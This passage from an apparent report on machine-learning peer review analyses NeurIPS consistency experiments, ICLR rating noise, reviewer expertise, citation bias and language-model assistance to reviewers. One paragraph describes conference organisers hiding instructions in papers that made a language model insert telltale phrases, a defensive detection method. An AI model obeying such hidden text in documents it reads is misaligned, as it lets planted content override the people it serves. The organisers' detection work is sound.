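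A bigger problem is that a reviewer can score well on all six measures and be wrong. Suppose a reviewer says that Section 4 of the survey lacks a baseline and asks for three benchmark comparisons in a named table. The review is specific, it refers to the paper and the authors can act on it, but no benchmark applies to their work. Kuznetsov and colleagues accept that quality may have fallen in some respect they did not measure, and leave the effects of reviewers' competence and AI assistance to later research. Text measures may also have become less informative in recent years, because language models make it easy to write long, well-organised reviews.

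They also suggest a statistical reason why people might perceive a decline that has not happened. If 5% of reviews are bad every year and each paper gets four reviews, about 19% of papers get at least one bad review. At NeurIPS, that would have been around 1,750 papers in 2020 and 4,000 in 2025, so many more angry authors could have complained online.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Planting an error in a paper avoids some of these difficulties, because the experimenter knows it is there. Dudík and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. The flaw may have been unusually hard to find, so the figure is not a general detection rate, but it is still a very poor result for a process that people rely on to catch mistakes.

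*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for real errors in 2,500 papers that reviewers had already approved for ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were probably minor, but 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of the ICLR papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake. The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

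Over the same years, the text measures of NeurIPS reviews did not decline. Reviewers may have missed more errors while writing reviews that looked just as thorough, or they may have caught the same share of a growing number of errors. Some of the errors the model flagged will also have been false alarms. Still, the results suggest that accepting flawed work is a common problem in mainstream machine learning, where most reviewers have relevant training.

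Neither result shows how much a specialist would add. Measuring that would require planting a sampling error in a paper based on a survey, sending copies to survey methodologists and to ordinary NeurIPS reviewers, and counting how many in each group found it.

### The trained novices at ICML 2020

The closest a machine-learning conference has come to such a comparison is between reviewers with different experience, not different disciplines. The organisers of ICML 2020 also gave extra help to the 52 students and recent graduates they had recruited through trial reviews. A senior researcher answered the novices' questions, and they received examples of good practice, such as how to lead a discussion. When the organisers noticed common faults in the first drafts, such as comments about the authors instead of the paper, they asked the novices to fix them. All this took about half as much work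 as one meta-reviewer's job.

| | Novices | Main pool |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-reviewers' rating of the review (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Length of review in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 58% |
| Updated the review after the rebuttal | 61% | 43% |
| Initial score given to papers (1–6) | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| Self-rated expertise (1–4) | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Self-rated confidence (1–4) | 3.05 | 3.03 |

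All the differences except those in scores and confidence are statistically significant. Meta-reviewers did not know which reviewers were novices. The advantage doesn't seem to come from attending famous universities, since 305 reviewers in the main pool from the same five institutions averaged only 2.11.

The novices had easier conditions than the main pool. They reviewed an average of 3.0 papers each, against 5.4, and the papers were closer to their own work (average similarity 0.88, against 0.77). Almost all of them got papers they had asked for. Their reviews were also two-thirds longer, which may have raised their ratings regardless of content, as it did for the padded reviews at NeurIPS. Stelmakh and colleagues both selected and mentored the novices, so they could not tell whether the selection or the mentoring helped.

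The result still makes it hard to argue that only established researchers can review well. Goldberg and colleagues report that chairs at NeurIPS 2020, where nobody had this special preparation, also rated less experienced reviewers slightly higher than experienced ones. A good publication record may not predict good reviewing either. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) covers CCN 2023, a conference on computational approaches to the mind and brain, and finds no relationship between how well people reviewed and how well their own papers scored.

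However, that analysis counts reviewers as good if their scores are close to the average. If three reviewers like a survey and the fourth, a methodologist, gives it a 2 because the sample is worthless, the methodologist looks like the worst of the four.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

The novices at ICML reported less expertise than other reviewers but were just as confident in their reviews. They may have made up for lower expertise with more effort, or confidence may depend mostly on temperament. Either way, an area chair who looked only at the confidence scores would not have seen the difference in expertise.

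In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal compared scores and confidence in 4,332 reviews from ICLR 2019. More confident reviewers tended to give scores further from the middle of the scale, but the correlation was only 0.15, so confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in that distance. Sun and Kejriwal measured how decisive the reviewers were, and a decisive reviewer can still be wrong about a paper.

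Self-rated expertise has similar problems. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, has applicants review one another's requests for observing time and asks how familiar they are with each topic. According to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), people rated reviews by those with little knowledge of a topic about as highly as reviews by those in the field. Expertise in the topic may add little there, since all the reviewers are astronomers. But the people who rated the reviews may not have noticed what the less expert reviewers missed.

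### Closeness and novelty in grant proposals

Researchers submitting work from outside a field tend to assume that a reviewer from their own field would treat them more kindly. The best evidence comes from grant applications, where researchers have been able to assign evaluators at random. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped an American medical school run a competition for research ideas on endocrine diseases. They recruited 142 medical researchers from inside and outside this area and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities. The evaluators gave 2,130 scores in total, each from 1 to 10.

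To measure the distance between an evaluator and a proposal, they compared the medical keywords on the evaluator's publications with those that a professional librarian assigned to the proposal. They ranked the distances from 0 (closest) to 1 (furthest) and fitted this model:

scoreᵢⱼ = β · distanceᵢⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ stands for everything about proposal i that affects all its scores, including its true quality, which does not need to be measured. bⱼ is how generous evaluator j is in general, εᵢⱼ is random error, and β is the effect of distance after accounting for the other terms.

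The estimate of β was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.33, so the most distant evaluators scored the same proposal almost a point higher than the closest ones did. Without the term for generosity, the estimate was 1.10. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. These effects are substantial, since scores typically varied by only 1.7 points once the researchers had allowed for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

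Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more in a proposal than other people do, and that much of it is problems. The results do not fit the theory that evaluators promote their own field. They also contradict the assumption, in Stelmakh, Shah and Singh's simulation of paper assignment, that poorly matched reviewers make random errors but are right on average. In the medical competition, poorly matched evaluators were too generous on average, at least by the experts' standards.

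The researchers also measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one.

The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the topic, the applicant's record and the way the proposal was written. They could do this for only 689 of the scores. Without these adjustments, the estimate shrinks to 0.25 points and is no longer statistically significant. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

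### Insiders at the National Institutes of Health

A study of real funding decisions seems to point the other way. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where evaluators know who the applicants are. She concluded that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method in detail. Li had records of almost 100,000 applications and called a reviewer "related" to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so she couldn't just compare applicants who had related reviewers with those who had none. Panels have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. She therefore compared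 applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones.

In such data, a biased reviewer should help every applicant in the area, while a well-informed one should help the strong applicants and hurt the weak ones. Li measured quality by counting citations to the applicants' later publications, including papers on projects that NIH had turned down. She found both patterns. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Panels also distinguished much better between strong and weak applicants when at least one permanent member worked in the area.

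Reviewers' knowledge of closely related research improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Excluding these reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This estimate uses citations to measure quality, which may undervalue good work in small fields.

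The two studies can both be right, because they measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau's evaluators knew the topic but not who had written the proposal, while Li's reviewers knew the applicant's name and had used their work. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) tried to separate the two in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, using 1,450 reviews of biomedical proposals that named the applicants. Reviewers who rated themselves more expert were again harsher, so knowing the applicants' names did not cancel the effect. Since 90% of these reviewers placed themselves in the top part of the expertise scale, the study mostly compared experts with slightly more expert reviewers.

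*Community review*, however, found that scores rose slightly with self-rated expertise, with a correlation of 0.1, in a series of small grant rounds in an open-science community. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) predicted that reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge would agree with one another more than ordinary panel members, but found slightly more disagreement among them in an analysis of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders.

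### Would a closer reviewer be harsher at NeurIPS?

The medical results may also apply to NeurIPS, because its reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, as in Boudreau's competition, and because specialists in any subject should notice problems that other people miss. If so, a survey methodologist might score the survey of AI researchers lower than a vision specialist would, because the methodologist knows how a low response rate can affect the results. Authors who ask for a reviewer from their own discipline might then get a fairer decision but a lower score. The conference would benefit most from having methodologists review bad surveys, but the authors have no reason to ask for them.

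On the other hand, Boudreau's evaluators judged short proposals for research not yet done, whereas NeurIPS reviewers judge finished papers. More importantly, the evaluators were all medical researchers at one institution. Someone who studies hearts may know little about hormones but probably agrees with an endocrinologist about what a good experiment looks like, whereas a vision specialist and a survey methodologist may not agree about that. A vision specialist reviewing a paper based on a survey may treat the lack of a model or a benchmark as a fault when it isn't one, rather than overlook the survey's real faults. Rolnick and colleagues say this happens to applied papers.

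So distance from a paper could make a reviewer more lenient or harsher, depending on whether the reviewer is unfamiliar with its topic or its methods. A reviewer who shares a paper's methods but not its topic may be too lenient. One who knows the topic but not the methods may judge the paper's omissions too harshly and its contents too leniently. This conjecture would fit both the grant experiment and the complaints of applied researchers, but testing it would require knowing which discipline each reviewer at a machine-learning conference trained in.

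Li's results suggest a different caution about recruiting insiders. A methodologist who has spent twenty years on surveys may believe the field needs more of them, and so favour a mediocre one. At NIH, insiders' knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their preferences harmed them. At a conference with hardly any survey specialists, the first few would probably add more knowledge than insiders did on NIH panels, which already had plenty of specialists.

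### Citation bias

Reviewers also seem to favour papers that cite them. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, studied this at ICML 2020 and at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. They looked at papers that cited at least one of their reviewers and left at least one uncited. Comparing these reviewers' scores for the same paper removes the effect of its quality, much as the term aᵢ does in Boudreau's model. The researchers also adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper.

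| Conference and analysis | Papers | Extra score from a cited reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, linear model | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, linear model | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched reviewers | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

For the last row, the researchers compared only reviewers who were alike on all the characteristics they had measured. This requires fewer assumptions but leaves few papers. They also removed cases where an uncited reviewer had rightly complained that the paper should have cited their work. They did not remove such cases from the larger ICML analysis, where they estimate that about 5% of the uncited reviewers are affected.

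One extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 points would move it up by roughly 2.5%. That could decide a borderline case but would rarely get a weak paper accepted. The study is observational, and cited reviewers may be more lenient for some reason that the data don't capture. The effect also doesn't require dishonesty, since people can easily think better of a paper whose authors appreciate their work.

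Knowing a paper's subject and being cited in it may therefore affect a reviewer's score in opposite directions. If Boudreau's results carry over to conference papers, a reviewer who knows the subject well will be harsher, but somewhat less so if the paper cites their work.

A paper that builds on another field's literature would seem to be at a disadvantage here. If it mostly cites survey research journals, and hardly anyone in the reviewer pool publishes in them, it will rarely be assigned a reviewer whom it cites. This is an inference, because Stelmakh and colleagues did not compare papers from different disciplines.

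Even if the inference is correct, the disadvantage is probably small. Only 30% of ICML submissions had a cited reviewer, so most mainstream papers didn't get the bonus either. By the ICML estimates, having one such reviewer out of four raises a paper's average score by only 0.04 to 0.1 points. The survey of AI researchers might not be at a disadvantage anyway, because its authors would cite many AI papers in the introduction. It could even gain from a reviewer who knows nothing about questionnaires but likes seeing their own work on language models cited.

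### Language models as reviewers' assistants

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, could in principle give any reviewer some knowledge of survey methods. Dudík and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on reviewers' use of these models at ICML 2026, which had 17,886 reviewers. Some reviewers were not allowed to use them. Others could use them to understand a paper or related work and to polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper, look for its weaknesses or draft the review.

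In the main track, 16,877 papers had authors who had agreed to either policy. The organisers randomly moved 10% of these papers to the ban and compared them with the rest.

| | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
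| Area chairs' rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance, average scores and average confidence are small enough to be due to chance. Reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use language models, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed half of that advantage. In a separate comparison, the organisers randomly assigned policies to reviewers instead of to papers and examined 940 papers that had a reviewer from each group. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, and the area chairs' ratings did not differ significantly.

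These results show the effect of the rule rather than of the tools, because some reviewers broke the rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use admitted to at least one forbidden use. The true figures may be higher, because the survey was voluntary and left out reviewers whom the organisers had already caught. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that made a language model insert two telltale phrases into its answer. They rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers caught this way.

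The rule did change behaviour. A program that detects AI-generated text classed as human-written 48% of the reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35% of those by reviewers allowed limited use. But the gap is small enough that the experiment may have missed a real effect of the tools on scores. An average over thousands of mostly mainstream papers could also hide a larger effect on the few surveys among them.

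Under the rule, a vision specialist reviewing one of those surveys could ask a language model what non-response weighting is, but not whether the authors had done it wrong, which would have been more valuable help.

#### Can they replace a missing specialist?

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested the kind of AI help that reviewers are forbidden to use. He planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and gave the altered papers to leading language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In an older test by Liu and Shah, described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer-science papers. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the newer result is impressive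 given that most machine-learning reviewers have no training in psychology.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for surveys, because a bad one may leave out how many people declined to answer. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than authors' own.

Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter most when the reviewer is not an expert. A methodologist given a list of forty possible problems can cross out the false alarms in a few minutes, but a vision specialist may have to include all forty in the review or none. A sound survey could then receive a long list of objections that nobody on the committee can dismiss.

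Checking a criticism is often easier than thinking of it, though. If the vision specialist learns from a language model that only 15% of the invited researchers replied, they can find the number in the paper and ask the authors about it. It is harder to judge whether a 15% response rate ruins the forecast, because that depends on whether the people who replied expect faster progress than those who did not, and on what the authors did to find out. The reviewer could use a language model to assess that too, but would have to take the answer on trust.

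## How far a decision depends on which reviewers a paper draws

A survey of AI researchers might get into NeurIPS because one of its reviewers happens to know about response rates, when other reviewers would have rejected it. But reviewers also disagree about ordinary machine-learning papers, so nobody can blame a rejection on the reviewers' training without knowing how often a decision would change just because different people read the paper. NeurIPS has measured this twice by having two committees judge the same papers.

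### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Both committees reached a decision on 166 of them and disagreed about 43, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and its program chairs ran a larger version of the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe it in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They picked 10% of papers at random, and 882 of these were still under review when the first reviews came out. Each paper got two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, whom the organisers split at random between two copies of the paper. Different senior area chairs supervised the two copies, and neither committee knew that the paper had a duplicate.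 The authors found out just before they received the reviews, and the program chairs asked them to answer each set independently. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
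| Acceptance rate (a) | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement rate (d) | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

A disagreement rate of 23% may not sound too bad. But each committee rejects most papers, so the two would agree on many rejections even if neither had read anything. The last row of the table is more telling, and it follows from the two rows above it. On average, half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second did not, so these make up d/2 of all papers. The first committee accepted a share a of all papers. The share of its accepted papers that would change is therefore

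(d/2) / a

For 2021 this is (0.230 / 2) / 0.227, or about 0.51, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had started again with new reviewers. By the same reasoning, the chance that the other committee would have accepted a rejected paper was (d/2) / (1 − a), or about 15%.

For comparison, suppose both committees drew lots. The first would accept a paper that the second rejected with probability a(1 − a), and the reverse would be equally likely, so they would disagree on

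2a(1 − a)

of all papers. At the 2021 acceptance rate that is 35.1%, and 77% of the accepted papers would change. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. In 2014 drawing lots would have produced 38.7% disagreement, and the real committees again did about a third better.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become more or less random as the conference grew. But the first experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for its disagreement rate runs from 19% to 33%, so they could have missed a change of several points in either direction.

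The authors' behaviour may also have pushed the 2021 figure up. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and in 50 cases they commented on that copy alone. This would have widened the gap between the copies. It may also explain why the committees accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of other papers. Authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing the reviews, and the organisers counted these as agreement, which lowered the disagreement rate. Without them the rate rises to 26.6%, but the share of accepted papers that would change stays at 50.6%.

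### The area chairs' explanations

After the decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written and asked what they thought of the disagreement. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent chose the option that the paper was borderline and the committees had not really disagreed. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

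Area chairs had also marked which of their recommendations could easily have gone the other way. When the organisers stopped counting these cases as disagreements, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%, so a good part of the inconsistency comes from papers the chairs considered close calls. This inconsistency may still concern authors, because a borderline acceptance earns the same credential as any other.

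In other cases the committees disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee found a problem that the other had missed, such as very similar earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. NeurIPS rejected four papers for what it considered fatal flaws, although one committee had wanted to accept each of them. The committees could not agree on whether flaws in two other papers were fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both.

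The organisers did not report how often one committee had missed something, which would be the most useful figure for outside work, where a competent reviewer may see a problem that several others overlook. The survey would have measured this poorly anyway, because both committees replied for only 18 papers, and the reviewers who answered may have been more careful than the rest.

### Why a more selective conference would be more arbitrary

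The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 seldom agreed on which papers were the very best. NeurIPS picks some of its accepted papers for talks ("orals") or shorter "spotlight" presentations. If it had accepted only these, the two committees would have taken 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers and agreed on 3. Of the 54 acceptances, 48 (89%) would have gone to papers that the other committee did not choose. Choosing papers at random would have given 97%.

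An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 papers are outstanding, and each has a 30% chance of being chosen as a spotlight by a given committee. Another 300 papers are good, and each has a 5% chance. The committee would choose about 9 outstanding papers and 15 good ones. A second committee would choose about 3 of those 9 again and perhaps one of the 15, so most of the list would change. An outstanding paper is six times as likely to be chosen as a good one, but there are ten times as many good papers, so more of them are chosen.

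*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the longer paper on the same experiment, therefore warns that greater selectivity would make the process more arbitrary. Accepting more papers might not help either. When the organisers counted all the rejected papers marked "could be accepted" as acceptances, the committees' improvement over random selection was no larger than with the actual decisions. Spotlight selection is the hardest part of the process to repeat, which matters to employers who give extra credit for it.

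### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so it would help to compare their judgements with something outside the review process. Cortes and Lawrence used citations. They had first estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from reviewers' individual opinions rather than from the papers, after allowing for some reviewers marking everything higher than others.

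Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citation counts. They also traced where rejected papers had later appeared, and among these, papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

The result for accepted papers is probably less damning than it sounds. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation looks weaker when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Citations are also a doubtful measure of whether a paper was sound. A survey with a badly biased sample can collect thousands of citations if its headline number is striking, while a careful one that government planners use every year may collect few. The follow-up is therefore better evidence of whether reviewers can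 predict attention in the field than of whether they catch errors.

### Co-authors disagree too

Co-authors also disagree about their own papers, even though they know them better than reviewers do. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted more than one paper to NeurIPS 2021 to rank those papers by scientific contribution. When two co-authors ranked the same two papers without a tie, they put them in opposite orders 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

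The researchers also found that when NeurIPS had accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author preferred the rejected one 34% of the time. So authors disagree with the decisions about as often as they disagree with one another.

Rastogi and colleagues take this disagreement between co-authors as a reason to doubt that each paper has a single "true quality" which reviewers are trying to measure. The disagreement could also arise because co-authors prefer the papers they led, or understand only their own part of a paper. The researchers received only 35.5% of the rankings they asked for, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. But if three sociologists and a machine-learning researcher wrote two papers together, they might well rank the papers differently for the same reason that reviewers from those fields would.

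The survey also helps explain why so many authors feel cheated. Its organisers had told them that NeurIPS usually accepted about 21% of papers, but the median author still gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance. Predictions above 35% were unrelated to whether the paper was accepted. Even so, in more than 30% of the replies about papers that were later rejected, authors said the reviews had improved their opinion of their paper.

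### ICLR's ratings from 2023 to 2027

Neither experiment covers the conferences' growth since 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues studied it indirectly, through the public ratings at ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 in 2027. They used pre-rebuttal ratings where possible, because reviewers who have read one another's comments are no longer independent.

In their model, every paper has a quality s, and most papers are near the average, in the usual bell-shaped pattern with variance 1. A reviewer does not see s itself but a reading

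x = s + e

where e is a random error with variance v, drawn afresh for each review. The reviewer then converts x into one of the grades on the form. Two reviewers' underlying readings of the same paper have a correlation of

1 / (1 + v)

The researchers use v, the review noise, to compare how much reviews of the same paper differ with how much papers differ from one another. For each year, they found the v and the cut-offs between grades that best fit the ratings. In 2023, v was 2.73, which gives a correlation of 0.27. In 2027, it was 4.21, which gives 0.19.

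The model defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common, so nobody had to decide which papers were good. One can think of it as the average opinion a paper would get if the conference kept assigning reviewers from the same pool forever.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference for each year to see how the noise affects decisions. They assigned each imaginary paper a quality, drew ratings from the fitted model, and accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, breaking ties at random. Then they ran the simulation again with new reviewers.

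| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 4,833 | 6,954 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
| Correlation of two readings | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers that were in the top 32% by quality | 67.5% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again | 56.4% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Papers in the top tenth that were rejected | 13% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 25% |

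The number of papers is the only figure in this table that was counted; the others come from a simulation. The simulation rejects a quarter of the best papers, but nobody can check whether ICLR did the same, and ICLR had not yet made its 2027 decisions when the researchers collected their data on November 6. ICLR's area chairs also read the reviews and rebuttals, whereas the simulation ranks papers only by their average first rating.

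The simulation can still be compared with the NeurIPS experiments. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected if two committees chose papers at random and 100% is perfect agreement, the real 2021 committees scored about 35%. The simulated ICLR scores 36% in 2023, which suggests the model is not wildly off, and 22% in 2027.

#### Noise, fewer reviews and a coarser scale

Decisions can become noisier without reviewers becoming more careless. From 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. The share of ratings that were a clear accept (an 8 on a scale up to 10) dropped from 12.0% to 7.8%, and more papers scored near the acceptance threshold, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. It is unclear from the ratings whether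 the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

Two other things changed in 2027. Papers averaged 3.09 reviews in the November data, down from 3.90 the year before, and the form had four grades instead of six. Arbuzov and colleagues separated the effects by starting with the 2026 conference and changing one thing at a time.

| Simulated conference | Accepted papers in the top 32% by quality | Top-tenth papers rejected |
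|---|---|---|
| 2026 as it was | 63.8% | 17.3% |
| With 2027's noise | 63.1% | 18.5% |
| With 2027's noise and fewer reviews | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| With 2027's noise, fewer reviews and four grades | 58.4% | 25.3% |

Noise accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.4 points lost in that year. The order of the steps matters somewhat, since the coarser scale accounts for 2.2 points if it comes before the cut in reviews and 1.6 if it comes after. Over the whole period from 2023, noise explains a little under half of the nine-point fall, because the number of reviews hardly changed during the earlier, slower decline.

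A coarse scale does damage by creating ties. With three reviews and four grades, 21% of the simulated papers had an average score exactly at the acceptance threshold, for instance from two 2s and a 3. The simulation decided these papers at random. Real area chairs can use other information, so the new scale may do less damage than the simulation suggests. Having fewer reviews could also do less damage if late reviews arrived after November 6.

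Restoring the roughly 33,000 missing reviews would take about fifty years of one person's full-time work, at three hours per review. In the simulation, it would raise the share of accepted papers that are deserving from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### What discussion does to the scores

ICLR's reviewers agree much more after the rebuttal than before it. In 2025, among papers that reached a decision, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least that far above it.

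Reviewers may have changed their minds because the authors answered their objections, or they may have given way to the majority. In 2025, NeurIPS's program chairs suspected that some reviewers raised scores just to end an argument. Arbuzov and colleagues tested what giving way would do by itself. They simulated first ratings, then changed each one by the amount a real reviewer had changed a rating that started at the same grade and a similar distance from the paper's other ratings. These changes contained no new information about the paper. For 2025, agreement still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of accepted papers that were in the top 32% by quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

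This shows that growing agreement doesn't prove that discussion helps, but not that real discussions make decisions worse, since real authors do correct misunderstandings. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees discussed each paper separately. If discussion had brought each committee closer to the truth about a paper, the two should also have moved closer to each other. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it. Authors put uneven effort into their replies, which may have hidden some improvement.

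The one-sided changes matter when a survey's only low score comes from a methodologist who has noticed that the sample is useless. If the methodologist gives way, the unsound survey may be accepted with final scores that look like a consensus. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers who gave a paper its only low score raised that score in about half of cases. Papers with a single low review were accepted 53% of the time if the reviewer raised the score and 19% of the time if not. The data do not show whether the higher score led to the acceptance or followed it, and nobody knows how often the lone critic had understood the problem better than the other reviewers.

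### Has the process really become more random?

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used a similar model, but with final ratings, and reached a more cautious answer. Huang analysed 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that new reviewers would have changed 20% to 25% of the decisions. This share showed no reliable trend, even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

When Huang simulated committees of two reviewers for every year, the rate at which committees disagreed rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise disappeared once the simulation included withdrawn papers, and the remainder could be due to chance. Authors have become more likely to withdraw papers with low scores. This removes many papers on which any two committees would have agreed, so the disagreement rate among the remaining papers goes up without any change in how people review.

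Huang also checked the method against the 2021 experiment. Simulated committees with four reviewers each disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of decided papers. Allowing some chance in the final decision too raised the simulated disagreement to 25.7%, so part of the randomness may enter after the reviewers have finished.

The two analyses are consistent, since Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in ICLR's final ratings up to 2025. The rise appears in the first ratings, which better reflect what reviewers think on their own, while the final ratings are closer to what chairs use. Up to 2025, then, there is good evidence that reviewers' independent opinions became less informative, but not that decisions became more random. For 2027 there is a simulation based on an early snapshot. Only another experiment with two committees could settle whether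 decisions have become more random, and ICLR has not run one.

### Chance and shared bias

This kind of chance affects every paper. If another committee would reject half of the papers that one committee accepts, then some excellent papers on language models are also rejected, and some mediocre ones are accepted. A sociologist who submits one sound survey therefore learns very little about how the conference treats surveys, whether the paper is accepted or rejected.

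The experiments cannot, however, detect a bias that both committees share, so bias could be large even though chance also plays a large part. In 2021 the organisers assigned each paper a double set of reviewers from one pool and then split the set between the two committees. If 1% of the pool had survey training and assignment were random, two groups of four reviewers would include no such person about 92% of the time. If both committees then misjudged a survey in the same way, the experiment would count their mistake as agreement.

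A lone specialist's influence would be measured as inconsistency. Suppose an area chair in 2021 had invited a methodologist to review one copy of a paper. The rules barred that person from reviewing the other copy. If the methodologist had found a fatal bias in the sample, the two committees would probably have disagreed, and the paper would have raised the measured level of randomness. The process would have looked more reliable without the methodologist, even though its decision would have been worse.

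The analysis of ICLR has the same blind spot because of how it defines quality. Suppose that all reviewers undervalue a certain kind of paper by an amount b. The reading becomes

x = s + b + e

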